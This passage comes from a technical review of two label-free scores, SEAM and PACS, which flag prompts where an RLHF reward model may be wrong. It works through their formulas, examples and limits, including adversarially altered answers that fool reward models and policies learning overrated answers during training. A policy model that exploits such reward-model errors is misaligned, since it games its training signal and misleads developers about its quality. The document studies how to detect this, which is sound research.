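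The third version, Adv, starts from an answer already labelled as worse and uses software to make small changes to its wording until the reward model scores it above the reference. Judging by the examples in the paper's appendix, some changes are as minor as turning "CodeBlocks" into "codeblocks", so the altered answer should still be worse.

Adv is the only version that samples directly from the answers that fool the reward model. Every successful attack produces a positive error, so prompts differ only in the size of their errors and the likelihood of the answers, not in whether errors occur. With Contrast and GPT, a prompt can produce no errors, because the reward model may rank all thirty wrong answers below the reference.

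### Would the policy write these answers?

Lu and colleagues measured the length-normalised log-likelihood of each kind of wrong answer under their best policy. The last column shows the exponential of each figure, which is a typical probability per token.

| Source of wrong answers | Log-likelihood | Equivalent probability per token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT | −1.81 | 0.16 |
| Contrast | −3.07 | 0.05 |
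| Adv (three attack methods) | −9.17 to −9.87 | 0.0001 to 0.00005 |

The Adv figures are implausibly low for small changes to readable text. A model that guessed uniformly among Llama 2's 32,000 tokens would average −10.4 per token, so the altered answers are nearly as improbable as random tokens. Either the attacks changed the text far more than the printed examples suggest, or the length in the formula isn't a count of tokens. The order of the three sources is still plausible, since GPT-4's prose should be easier for a language model to predict than text with arbitrary alterations.

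An answer that the policy would almost never write makes a poor test because reinforcement learning rewards only answers that the policy writes, so errors on other answers don't affect training. Reinforcement learning can make a rare answer common, as happened with the odds in the first section, but the rarer the answer, the larger the reward error needed. Suppose answers are 50 tokens long, the reference answer has a log-probability of −2 per token, and β = 0.1. At the optimum, a lead of one reward point over the reference then adds 10 to an answer's relative log-probability. A fluent wrong answer at −2.2 per token starts 10 behind the reference, so a one-point error closes the gap. An altered answer at −9 per token starts 350 behind, so the reward model would have to overrate it by 35 points.

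Adversarial text can still reveal weaknesses in a reward model. Shen and colleagues attacked reward models ranging from a small GPT-2 to LLaMA 7B and found that all lost accuracy as changes to the text accumulated, though larger models lost less. These weaknesses matter if an adversary can submit text to the reward model, but they have much less bearing on what a policy trained with a KL penalty will learn.

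When Lu and colleagues used SEAM to filter training prompts, the GPT version worked best, followed by Contrast and then Adv. They attribute this order to how likely the wrong answers are. That is plausible, but the versions also contain different kinds of mistakes, and Adv is at a further disadvantage because it counts every successful attack as an error. A better test would vary only the likelihood, for instance by comparing more and less likely wrong answers from GPT-4.

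### One prompt worked through

Suppose the reward model gives "cyan, magenta and yellow", the reference answer to the question about subtractive primary colours, a reward of 2.0. The table has four wrong answers with invented rewards and likelihoods. These answers come from different sources to show how each source affects the total, but a real SEAM score would use thirty answers from the same source.

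| Wrong answer | Reward | Error | Log-likelihood per token | Error × probability per token | Error × log-likelihood |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Red, yellow and blue" (GPT) | 3.0 | 1.0 | −2.0 | 0.135 | −2.0 |
| "Red, green and blue" (Contrast) | 2.5 | 0.5 | −3.0 | 0.025 | −1.5 |
| "Printers use ink" (GPT) | 0.5 | 0 | −2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| A garbled answer (Adv) | 3.0 | 1.0 | −9.0 | 0.0001 | −9.0 |
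| Total | | | | 0.160 | −12.5 |

The fifth column adapts the definition by using the probability per token instead of the extremely small probability of the whole answer. "Red, yellow and blue" supplies about 84% of the total. It is a common misconception that the policy might well write and the reward model overrates. The garbled answer has an equally large error but supplies less than 0.1%, because the policy is much less likely to write it.

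The last column multiplies the error by the log-likelihood itself, and here the garbled answer supplies 72% of the total.

### Probability or log-probability?

The last column appears to be the version that Lu and colleagues used. After introducing the length-normalised log-likelihood, they note that the logarithm makes SEAM negative. The logarithm also changes which prompts get the worst scores.

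In the original definition, a prompt with no reward-model errors scores zero, the lowest possible score, and a high score is a warning. With log-likelihoods, the same prompt still scores zero, but zero is now the highest possible score, and a very negative score is the warning. In their filtering experiments, Lu and colleagues removed the 20% of prompts with the *lowest* scores. Under the original definition, this would have removed the prompts on which the reward model did best. The procedure makes sense only if the scores are negative, so the experiments almost certainly used some form of the log version. The front page of their code repository has only the abstract and a citation, with no formula, so anyone who reuses the code should check the sign and the weighting before removing any data.

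The log version reverses the weights as well as the order of the prompts. Reversing the order alone would be harmless. Suppose the reward model makes a single one-point error on each of two prompts, and the wrong answer has a log-likelihood of −2 per token on prompt A and −9 on prompt B. The definition, applied with per-token probabilities, gives A a score of about 0.135 and B about 0.0001, so A is the risky prompt. The log version gives −2 and −9, so B would be removed first. The answer that the policy would hardly ever write now counts four and a half times as much as the more likely one. Multiplying the scores by −1 doesn't help, because B still has the more extreme score.

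How much this matters depends on the spread of the likelihoods, which is probably modest among GPT-4's wrong answers. If most of their log-likelihoods lie between −1.5 and −2.5, the log version's weights differ by a factor of less than two, whereas the reward model's errors can range from zero to several points. The GPT score is then close to −1.8 times the sum of those errors, with the weights slightly skewed in the wrong direction. So the filter could still remove prompts on which the reward model is unreliable, and that alone may explain its success.

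If so, the experiments provide little support for the most distinctive part of SEAM, its use of the policy's likelihoods. Lu and colleagues compared SEAM with random removal and with a filter based on perplexity (how hard the text is for a Llama 2 model to predict). Neither comparison isolates the effect of the likelihoods. To do that, they would have needed to rank the prompts by reward-model error alone and see whether the results got worse.

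The researchers also computed SEAM with their best policy and reward model, then with the third-best and the fifth-best of each, and compared the 20% of prompts with the lowest scores. The list from the best pair overlapped by 72% with the list from the third-best pair and by 64% with the list from the fifth-best. Unrelated lists would overlap by 20%. The agreement is high enough to suggest that much of the score comes from the prompt and its reference answer rather than from how a particular policy and reward model fit together, although some overlap is expected because models trained on the same kind of data will share some errors.

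A simple fix is to exponentiate the length-normalised log-likelihood before multiplying it by the error, as in the fifth column of the table, and then remove the prompts with the *highest* scores. Likely answers would again count more than unlikely ones. However, length normalisation shrinks the differences between answers. Two 100-token answers with log-likelihoods of −2 and −3 per token get weights that differ by a factor of 2.7, although the policy is e^100 times as likely to generate the first. The new score can therefore rank prompts, but it no longer estimates how often the policy will encounter a reward-model error.

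### Is the reference answer always better?

SEAM defines errors relative to the reference answer. Lu and colleagues write that in the Contrast version the reference is "guaranteed" to be better than the borrowed answer, but earlier results from Shen and colleagues give reason to doubt this. Three of the researchers voted on 100 StackExchange examples and chose the intended answer in 81% of them, so the figure is rough. Some of the remaining 19% must be the raters' mistakes on technical questions. In other cases, the borrowed answer may have been as good or better. For example, someone who asks how to undo their latest Git commit and someone who asks how to undo it before sharing it may need the same command.

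If all of those disagreements came from good borrowed answers, a set of thirty would contain about six such answers. Whenever the reward model correctly scored one above the reference, SEAM would record an error. Under the original definition, these false errors would tend to have a large effect on the score, because the policy is relatively likely to write a borrowed answer that suits the question. This should be less of a problem in the GPT version, since GPT-4 is given the reference answer and told to write something worse. But nobody checks that its answer is worse, and it could easily improve on a poor reference by accident.

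A single reference is also used in all thirty comparisons, so one mistake in scoring it can count as many errors. Suppose the rewards of the thirty wrong answers are spread evenly between 0 and 2, and the reference deserves a 2. If the reward model gives the reference a 2, there are no errors, but if it gives a 1, fifteen wrong answers outscore the reference by an average of half a point, and the errors add up to 7.5. Averaging this out would take several reference answers per prompt, not more wrong answers, but StackExchange questions often have only one good answer.

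The problem is worse because an underrated reference may do no harm in training. The policy learns from the rewards of its own answers. If the reward model ranks those correctly but gives the human-written reference a low score because of its style, reinforcement learning on that prompt can work well even though SEAM marks the prompt for removal.

Conversely, the reward model may rank every constructed wrong answer below the reference and still misrank the policy's own answers. Lu and colleagues saw this pattern before they devised the score. On the prompts intended for reinforcement learning, their reward models distinguished well between reference answers and worse ones, but human evaluation found a high mismatch on the policies' own answers. SEAM was meant to detect this misranking automatically, but its automatic versions again compare a reference with a worse answer, which is much closer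 to the test that the reward models had already passed.

The gap in quality between the answers may explain part of this. A reference and a deliberately spoiled answer differ greatly in quality, while two policies' answers to the same question can be similar. Shen and colleagues found that reward models' scores were noisier for answers that people rated similarly, and warned that easy pairs make a reward model look better than it is. A prompt with a good SEAM score has passed a fairly easy test. A bad score is more informative if the reference is sound, because it means that the reward model preferred an answer that was meant to be worse.

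### Relative scores and changing models

Lu and colleagues acknowledge that SEAM is only a relative measure. It can rank the prompts in a dataset, but no threshold separates good prompts from bad ones. A rule that removes the lowest 20% will therefore discard a fifth of the prompts even if all of them are good, and will leave most of the bad prompts in place if half the dataset is bad.

SEAM scores are also hard to compare between models. Doubling all of a reward model's rewards doubles its SEAM errors, but if β is doubled too, the optimal policy stays the same. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) deals with a similar problem by standardising rewards before comparing two reward models, so that reward functions that would rank policies in the same order count as equal. Dividing SEAM's errors by the standard deviation of the reward model's scores would remove the effect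 of scale in a similar way. Changing the policy also changes the scores, even if the reward model stays the same. If a new policy gives the same wrong answers a log-probability of −2.4 per token instead of −1.8, every log-version score becomes a third more negative, even though the wrong answers have become less likely.

As a second limitation, Lu and colleagues note that they tested SEAM only offline. They computed the scores once, with the base policy and a fixed reward model, and then ran 200 steps of PPO. In online RLHF, developers update both models as new feedback arrives, so the initial scores soon go out of date. Lu and colleagues suggest splitting online training into a series of offline cycles and recomputing SEAM at the start of each, but they did not test this.

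The recomputation would be practical, though not trivial. Each prompt needs 31 rewards (for thirty wrong answers and the reference) and 30 likelihoods, so 10,000 prompts would take 310,000 passes through the reward model and 300,000 through the policy. The Contrast and GPT answers can be reused in every cycle because they don't depend on either model, but the Adv answers can't be, since the software found them by attacking one particular reward model.

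Rescoring the prompts would still leave the reward model lagging behind the policy within each cycle. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) proposes changing the reward model instead. Its method, R2M, gives the reward model the policy's hidden states (the numbers the network computes internally as it processes text) along with the prompt and answer, so that the reward can adjust as the policy changes. A theorem in the paper shows that this lowers an upper bound on the reward model's error, provided that the added information is well enough aligned with the true reward. Lowering this bound doesn't guarantee a smaller error in practice, but R2M has a clear advantage over SEAM because it needs no supply of wrong answers.

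## Comparing likelihood with reward on the policy's own answers (PACS)

PACS compares reward with likelihood on answers the policy has written. Unlike SEAM, it doesn't need wrong answers that the policy might plausibly write, which are hard to construct.

### Two measures from one set of samples

Liu and colleagues sample N answers to each prompt from the base policy (eight in their main experiments) and record the reward and the total log-probability of each. Simply subtracting the log-probability from the reward would not give a useful score, because the two are on such different scales. One answer in their data, about motivating people to serve in an army, has a reward of −3.69 and a log-probability of −288.25, a difference of 284.56. Flipping the sign of the reward would only raise the difference to 291.94.

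They therefore standardise both numbers within the prompt:

$$\mathrm{PACS}(x,y) = \left|\frac{r(x,y)-\mu_r}{\sigma_r} - \frac{\log \pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y\mid x)-\mu_\pi}{\sigma_\pi}\right|$$

Here μ_r and σ_r are the mean and standard deviation of the N answers' rewards, and μ_π and σ_π are the mean and standard deviation of their log-probabilities. An answer whose reward is one standard deviation above average and whose log-probability is one standard deviation below has a PACS of 2. Subtracting the mean reward for the prompt removes the arbitrary shift that a reward model can add to the rewards of all answers to that prompt.

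The other measure describes the prompt as a whole. Take every pair of answers and call it concordant if the reward and the log-probability put the two answers in the same order, and discordant if they put them in opposite orders. With C concordant and D discordant pairs, the rank correlation is

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{N(N-1)/2}$$

It is 1 if the two orderings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Liu and colleagues call this the "Kendall-Tau Distance", but their formula is Kendall's rank correlation, which increases with agreement. The usual Kendall tau distance increases with disagreement because it counts discordant pairs, so anyone who reproduces the method with a library function for the distance will rank the prompts backwards.

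For 10,000 prompts and N = 8, the policy has to generate 80,000 answers and the reward model has to score them. The log-probabilities require almost no extra computation, because the policy produces them as it generates the answers.

### A worked example

Suppose the policy writes four answers to a prompt. The table gives invented rewards and log-probabilities, with PACS computed before rounding.

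| Answer | Reward | Log-probability | Standardised reward | Standardised log-probability | PACS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2 | −60 | 1.26 | −1.34 | 2.61 |
| B | 1 | −40 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| C | −1 | −50 | −0.63 | −0.45 | 0.19 |
| D | −2 | −30 | −1.26 | 1.34 | 2.61 |

Only the pair B and C has the same order on both measures. The other five pairs are discordant, so τ = (1 − 5)/6 = −0.67. The Pearson correlation between reward and log-probability is −0.71.

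A and D have the same PACS, but the reward model scores A higher than the policy does and D lower. Liu and colleagues describe a high PACS as a sign that the reward model gives a high score to an answer the policy is unlikely to write, which fits A but not D. Reinforcement learning will make A more likely and D less likely, so A is the more useful answer to check first for reward hacking. Leaving out the absolute value would distinguish the two cases without extra computation.

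Suppose the answers are 60, 20, 50 and 10 tokens long, so their log-probabilities per token are −1, −2, −1 and −3. Using these instead of the totals, with the same rewards, changes the Pearson correlation from −0.71 to +0.57. A's PACS falls from 2.61 to 0.36, and C now has the largest conflict, at 1.54.

This sensitivity extends beyond the invented example. When a policy writes its own answers, each token lowers the log-probability by a roughly similar amount on average, so the total mostly reflects length. In the example, length and total log-probability have a correlation of −0.98. PACS with total log-probabilities therefore largely compares reward with brevity, and a reward model that prefers long answers will seem to conflict with almost any policy. A preference for length is a common fault in reward models, but it is easier to find by counting tokens. Length-normalised log-likelihood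 is a better default here, despite its bias towards predictable text.

### PACS as a correlation

Write u_i for the standardised reward of answer i and v_i for its standardised log-probability. If the standard deviations divide by N (population standard deviations), the average of u_i² is 1, the average of v_i² is 1, and the average of u_i v_i is the Pearson correlation ρ. So

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{PACS}_i^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(u_i-v_i)^2 = 1+1-2\rho = 2(1-\rho)$$

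In the worked example, both sides equal 3.41. For a whole prompt, the mean squared PACS therefore contains the same information as the correlation between reward and log-probability. PACS adds a breakdown by answer, showing which answers lower the correlation.

Some software divides by N − 1 when computing a standard deviation, which multiplies the right-hand side by (N − 1)/N, or 7/8 with eight answers. A threshold tuned on one implementation may therefore be wrong for another.

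Liu and colleagues select prompts by their mean PACS, not the mean square. The square of a mean can't exceed the mean of the squares, so a mean PACS of m is possible only if m² ≤ 2(1 − ρ), or

$$\rho \le 1-\frac{m^2}{2}$$

The correlation can't go below −1, so the mean PACS can't exceed 2. The next table applies the formula to the thresholds used in the experiments, which were 1.4, 1.5 and 1.6 for safety and 1, 1.2 and 1.5 for helpfulness. The last column assumes a large sample in which rewards and log-probabilities jointly follow a normal distribution.

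| Mean PACS above | Correlation must be below | Correlation needed with normally distributed scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 1.2 | 0.28 | −0.13 |
| 1.4 | 0.02 | −0.54 |
| 1.5 | −0.13 | −0.77 |
| 1.6 | −0.28 | Out of reach |

A mean PACS above 1.6 therefore requires a correlation below −0.28, and usually far below it, because a correlation of −0.28 gives a mean of 1.6 only if every answer has the same PACS. The worked example has a correlation of −0.71, but two of its answers have almost no conflict, so its mean PACS is just under 1.4 and it would miss all three safety thresholds. If the scores are normally distributed, even a correlation of −1 gives a mean of only 1.596. A sample of eight answers can differ enough from a normal distribution for some prompts to exceed 1.6, but likelihood and reward will generally have to rank the answers in nearly opposite orders.

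Small samples also produce apparent conflicts by chance. With eight answers per prompt, about one prompt in five will have a rank correlation of −0.29 or lower even if reward and log-probability are unrelated. Liu and colleagues screen prompts by rank correlation before they apply the PACS threshold, but this isn't an independent check, because both measures come from the same eight answers and the same chance reversals affect both. Sampling more answers, or a new set for the prompts that look worst, would help more.

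Another drawback of standardising is that it discards the size of the differences. If the rewards in the example are multiplied by 0.01, so that they run from 0.02 to −0.02, every PACS stays the same. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A's original four-point lead over D means that 98% of people should prefer A. The new lead of 0.04 means 51%, which is almost no preference. M_+, the pairwise measure from Huang and colleagues, keeps the size of the margins but needs a tuned β. A simple precaution with PACS is to set aside prompts whose rewards barely vary.

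If all the answers are identical, both standard deviations are zero and PACS is undefined. Code that adds a tiny constant to the denominators to avoid dividing by zero will report a PACS of 0, so a policy that had collapsed onto a single answer would look free of conflict. It will also report a rank correlation of 0, because every pair is tied. This might explain an odd row in the results of Liu and colleagues, where the average PACS is 0.0003 but the average rank correlation is only 0.0019. With varied answers, a PACS that low would normally come with a rank correlation close to 1.

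### Restoring the base policy and β

Liu and colleagues justify comparing likelihood with reward by using their simpler formula for the optimal policy, which is proportional to exp(r(x, y)) alone. If this formula applied here, an optimal policy's log-probabilities would equal the rewards plus a constant for each prompt, and any other difference would show how far a policy was from the optimum.

But the DPO paper by Rafailov and colleagues, one of the works they cite for it, includes the base policy and β. *EXACT* (2026), which concerns adapting a model's answers to individual users, shows that the KL-penalised objective has a unique optimum, so the simpler formula can't be another solution to the same problem. The two formulas agree only if β is 1 and the base policy gives every answer the same probability, and in that case the log-probabilities are all equal and PACS is undefined.

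With the missing parts restored, the optimum is

$$\log \pi^*(y\mid x) = \log \pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y\mid x) + \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} - \log Z(x)$$

Leaving out β doesn't affect PACS, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels any constant scale, but leaving out the base policy changes what the score means. PACS measures the disagreement between two terms that training adds together. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) treats this sum as a form of Bayes' rule, with the base policy as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. A high PACS then means the evidence conflicts with the prior. Some conflict is useful, because if rewards always ranked answers in the same order as the base policy, reinforcement learning could only exaggerate the preferences the policy already had.

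So PACS measures how strongly the reward model disagrees with the base policy's ordering. Whether the reward changes that ordering in the optimal policy also depends on β, which PACS leaves out. The table shows log π_base + r/β for the four answers from the worked example, with the highest value in each column in bold. These values are the optimal policy's log-probabilities before subtracting log Z(x), which is the same for all four answers.

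| Answer | PACS | Base policy | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2.61 | −60 | −56 | −40 | **20** |
| B | 0.19 | −40 | −38 | **−30** | 0 |
| C | 0.19 | −50 | −52 | −60 | −90 |
| D | 2.61 | **−30** | **−34** | −50 | −110 |

D remains the most likely of the four answers while β is above 0.3. B is the most likely when β is between 0.3 and 0.05, and A is the most likely below 0.05. This fits the limit described in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), where the policy concentrates on the highest-reward answers among those the base policy can write as β shrinks.

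In the middle of that range, PACS works poorly as a warning of reward hacking. At β = 0.1, training moves B from second place to first, yet B has one of the two lowest PACS scores. If the reward model has overrated B, the score does not reveal it. An overrated answer is most likely to take over when its reward and its starting probability are both fairly high, and that combination keeps PACS low. Anyone who knows β can calculate the sum in the table from the same data and see which answers training favours. PACS is more useful for finding answers that the two models rank differently, whether or not training would make them common.

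The formula also shows why it matters that PACS compares likelihood with reward within each prompt, on answers from the base policy. In *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024) sampled about 50,000 answers from a Llama 2 7B model trained with RLHF and compared each answer's reward with its log-probability under the model from before RLHF. The Spearman rank correlation, which isn't on the same scale as Kendall's, was 0.38. When they resampled the answers into large collections, the Pearson correlation between the collections' average reward and average log-probability was −0.93.

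This reversal follows from the sum and doesn't mean that training went wrong. In large samples from an optimally trained policy, the average of log π* is almost constant, so a sample with a higher average log π_base must have a lower average reward. Averaging rewards and log-probabilities over a whole dataset before comparing them could therefore suggest a severe conflict in a well-trained model. The 0.38 figure isn't a baseline for PACS, because it pools answers to different prompts and comes from a policy after training.

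### Four types of conflict

Liu and colleagues distinguish two causes of conflict, complementary knowledge and shared ignorance. Each can produce conflicts in either direction, where a likely answer has a low reward or an unlikely answer has a high reward, so there are four types of conflict. Their examples are harmful answers, so the reward model has the better ranking in the first direction and the policy has it in the second.

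| Type | Likelihood under the policy | Reward | Effect of reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complementary knowledge, held by the reward model | High | Low | Suppresses a harmful answer |
| Complementary knowledge, held by the policy | Low | High | Undoes something the policy had learned |
| Shared ignorance, low reward | High | Low | Suppresses a harmful answer by luck |
| Shared ignorance, high reward | Low | High | Promotes a harmful answer that the policy had avoided by luck |

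The answer about grooming trafficking victims is the first type, and the answer about hiding toxic waste is the last. The army answer has a low reward, −3.69, and Liu and colleagues list it among the strong conflicts, so its log-probability of −288.25 must count as high for that prompt. It could be either type of likely answer with a low reward, because we can't tell from these two numbers whether the reward model had learned to penalise such advice or gave it a low score for some unrelated reason. We can't even call the answer likely without comparing it with other answers to the prompt, because the same total could come from 200 tokens with a typical probability of 0.24 or 100 tokens with a typical probability of 0.06.

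The cause matters because a developer might be able to rely on one model if it has the relevant knowledge, but has to get that knowledge from outside if neither model has it. In the safety experiment, the training data give some indication of the cause. PKU-SafeRLHF labels 19 categories of harm. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the policy, a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, on seven of them and trained the reward model, a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, on eight, with one category in common. That leaves six categories that only the policy saw in this training, seven that only the reward model saw, and five that neither saw. Most developers don't have training data divided this clearly, and even here both models may have learned about any of the categories in pretraining.

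The mean-PACS filter is probably better at finding complementary knowledge than shared ignorance. Liu and colleagues argue that conflicts often indicate shared ignorance, but the arithmetic above suggests otherwise, at least for the conflicts that pass their thresholds. Two models that know nothing about a topic should rank answers in unrelated ways, not in opposite ways. Unrelated rankings have a correlation near zero and, with normally distributed scores, a mean PACS of about 1.13, below all three safety thresholds. Passing those thresholds usually requires systematically opposed rankings. Some prompts will pass by chance, but otherwise the likelier causes are that one model knows something the other doesn't, or that the two respond in opposite ways to a superficial feature such as length.

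### Errors that both models share

The claim that agreement is low-risk fails most clearly when both models rank the same bad answer highest. If the rewards in the worked example stay the same but the log-probabilities are reversed, so that A has −30, B −40, C −50 and D −60, the correlation becomes 0.99 and no answer has a PACS above 0.19. A is then both the most likely answer under the policy and the one with the highest reward. Even if A is harmful, PACS treats the prompt as one of the safest in the dataset, and training with β = 0.1 doubles A's lead over B in log-probability from 10 to 20.

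How many errors go unnoticed depends on how independent the two models' errors are. In the table below, each model is assumed to rank 70% of answer pairs correctly, and independent errors are compared with errors correlated at 0.5.

| | Independent errors | Errors with a correlation of 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pairs on which the models disagree | 42% | 21% |
| Pairs on which both are wrong | 9% | 19.5% |
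| Share of the reward model's errors hidden by agreement | 30% | 65% |

Whether the models' errors are independent or correlated, the reward model is wrong in half of the disagreements, so the flagged pairs are equally worth checking. But if the errors are correlated, people who checked every disagreement would find only about a third of the reward model's mistakes. When the models agree, both are wrong 16% of the time with independent errors and 25% of the time with correlated errors. Agreement is some evidence that a ranking is right, but here it is hardly strong enough to justify skipping review on questions where mistakes are dangerous.

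Correlated errors are likely when the reward model and the policy share a base architecture, as they do in the experiments in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested what reward models carry over from the language models they are built on. Ten leading reward models, based on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama, scored one-word answers to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models gave relatively high rewards to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and the Gemma-based models to words about relationships, such as "love".

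The researchers found the same difference in the log-probabilities of the underlying language models, both before and after instruction tuning. PACS can't detect a preference inherited from the base model if it raises both an answer's reward and its likelihood. Preferring "freedom" to "love" isn't an error, and the researchers tested single words, not full answers. But the result shows that reward and likelihood can agree because the models share an origin, rather than because people's preferences support both.

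Christian and colleagues also trained Gemma and Llama reward models on identical preference data to see whether the difference disappeared. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early in training, then levelled off about a third of the way through. With data from another source, roughly 100,000 or more comparisons were enough to reduce the gap. More data may not always be enough, since two reward models from other researchers still had a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, though their training method was designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text.

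Choosing a reward model from a different family than the policy should help, but it doesn't guarantee independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models, drawn from a large set, on questions both got wrong. Two related Llama models gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. A Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly known connection, did so more than 99% of the time. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors, so using better models won't necessarily make their errors more independent.

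Other tests also found that models make correlated errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. None of these studies compared a policy's likelihoods with a reward model's scores, and multiple-choice questions offer few ways to be wrong, so the figures don't transfer directly to that comparison. Still, given these results, it is a poor default to assume that the two models' errors are independent.

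The PACS experiments probably understate how often a policy and a reward model make the same errors. Both models came from the Pythia family, but Liu and colleagues trained them on mostly different categories of harm, so one was more likely to detect what the other missed. If a developer trains both models on similar data, more of their errors will probably coincide.

Training on the reward also moves the policy's log-probabilities towards the reward model's ordering, whether or not that ordering is right, because at the optimum they include the term r/β. In the original worked example with β = 0.1, the correlation between reward and log-probability rises from −0.71 before training to +0.71 at the optimum. A fall in PACS during training is therefore weak evidence that the policy is improving, and low scores are less reassuring on a trained policy than on the base policy. To find out how many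 errors the score misses, a developer would have to send a random sample of low-PACS answers to human reviewers along with the high-PACS ones.

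## Checking a label-free score against human raters

To test a label-free score, researchers need human judgments of some of the scored items so they can check whether the reward model disagrees with people more often where the score is high. Lu and colleagues collected suitable judgments before they devised SEAM, but they used them to show that the problem exists and did not test SEAM against them.

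### The human measurement

The researchers drew 1,000 StackExchange prompts from the set intended for reinforcement learning and had the best and fifth-best of ten policies answer each one. Most of the ten were fine-tuned on different amounts of data. If quality rose with the amount of data, the best policy had seen 10,000 examples and the fifth-best 800. Raters with expertise in computer science, who could use tools such as search engines, chose the better answer in each pair without knowing which policy had written which. The best reward model then scored the same pairs.

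The reward model and the raters chose different answers in about 40% of pairs. The paper's abstract gives 35% and doesn't explain the difference. The 40% figure has better support because an appendix table gives a match rate of 60.5% for the same base model, Llama 2 7B.

That table also covers larger versions of Llama 2. Its headings for two quality measures appear to be swapped, so the version below assigns the headings based on the values.

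| Base model | Match with raters | Reward model's accuracy on ordinary StackExchange pairs | Policy quality (GPT-4 grade out of 10) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 60.5% | 66.1% | 5.24 |
| Llama 2 13B | 60.7% | 66.9% | 5.30 |
| Llama 2 70B | 60.4% | 67.6% | 5.35 |

A tenfold increase in size didn't improve the match with human raters, but it hardly improved anything else either. Each match rate has a sampling error of about 3 points, so the experiment would probably have missed a rise of 1.5 points, which is how much accuracy on ordinary pairs improved. The results rule out a large benefit from scale over this range, but not a small one. Lu and colleagues also describe the comparison as a reanalysis of their earlier data, so it is unclear whether raters judged any new answers from the larger policies.

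### What a 40% mismatch means

Two judges who choose at random disagree on 50% of pairs, so a mismatch of 40% is only 10 points better than chance. The right baseline may be harder to beat than chance, because one policy was better than the other. If people preferred that policy's answers 60% of the time, a rule that always chose it would agree with them about as often as the reward model did.

On the other hand, some of the mismatches must be the raters' mistakes. Suppose that every pair has a better answer, that the reward model finds it with probability a and a rater with probability h, and that their errors are independent. They match when both are right or both are wrong, so the match rate A is

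$$A = ah + (1-a)(1-h)$$

Solving for the reward model's accuracy gives

$$a = \frac{A-(1-h)}{2h-1}$$

If raters are right 85% of the time, a match rate of 60% implies an accuracy of 0.45/0.70, or about 64%. The table repeats the calculation for other levels of rater accuracy and for the 65% match rate that the abstract implies.

| Rater accuracy | How often two raters would agree | Reward model's accuracy if the match rate is 60% | If the match rate is 65% |
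| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 100% | 60% | 65% |
| 90% | 82% | 63% | 69% |
| 85% | 75% | 64% | 71% |
| 80% | 68% | 67% | 75% |
| 70% | 58% | 75% | 88% |

The correction also magnifies the sampling error. With 85% rater accuracy, the 3 points become about 4.

Researchers can use the second column to choose a row, since they can measure agreement between raters without knowing the right answers. Lu and colleagues used several raters but don't report how many judged each pair or how often they agreed. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues had people choose the best of four texts, so chance agreement was 25%. The researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time. They agreed with hired labellers 46% of the time on summaries and 38% on which continuation of a story had the most positive tone.

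Four-way rates aren't directly comparable with two-way rates. A rough conversion keeps the same fraction of the distance between chance and perfect agreement, which turns 60% into 73%. Two people who agree on 73% of pairs are each right about 84% of the time under the model above, so 85% is a reasonable guess for the accuracy of careful raters who understand the task the same way. By the same conversion, the hired labellers were right about 70% of the time on summaries. If the StackExchange raters were no better than that, the reward model could be right on 75% of pairs.

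The assumption of independent errors matters at least as much. People and reward models may both wrongly prefer a long or confident answer, and when both are wrong about a pair, it counts as a match. With 85% rater accuracy and a correlation of only 0.2 between the two sets of errors, a 60% match rate implies that the reward model is right 54% of the time, compared with 64% if the errors were independent. The reward model's accuracy can therefore be higher or lower than the match rate, and 60% is a reasonable figure to quote as long as readers don't take it for that accuracy.

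Lu and colleagues' table suggests that the 7B reward model is mediocre on StackExchange answers in general, whoever wrote them. That would explain the mismatch more simply than their interpretation, a discrepancy between the reward model and the policy. The reward model agreed with recorded preferences on only 66.1% of ordinary StackExchange pairs, so it was wrong, or at odds with the site's users, about a third of the time. Its match rate on the policies' answers was less than 6 points lower, and a modest allowance for rater error would close most of that gap. StackExchange preferences are noisy too, so the true gap could be larger.

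The experiment may also understate how hard the reward model's task is in reinforcement learning, where it has to distinguish between answers from a single policy. These tend to be more alike than answers from two policies of different quality. Ziegler and colleagues point out that the right choice is least clear, even to people, when outputs are similar.

### The missing item-level test

Lu and colleagues had human judgments for 1,000 prompts and computed SEAM for the dataset those prompts came from. This is almost everything needed to test SEAM directly, but they do not report whether a prompt's SEAM score correlates with whether the raters disagreed with the reward model on that prompt.

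The evidence is indirect. Removing prompts with a human-measured mismatch improved training, and so did removing prompts with the worst SEAM scores. But both filters could help while removing different prompts. One might remove questions that the reward model misjudges, and the other might remove questions with poor reference answers. Reporting how far the two lists overlapped would have helped settle this without further experiments.

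In their main experiments on PACS, Liu and colleagues used gold reward models and GPT-4o in place of human raters. In some runs, the same gold reward model supplied labels and then graded the trained policies, so a policy that learned the reward model's mistakes would get credit for them. GPT-4o also supplied labels and compared the finished policies, but this is only a partial check because GPT-4o is also a model.

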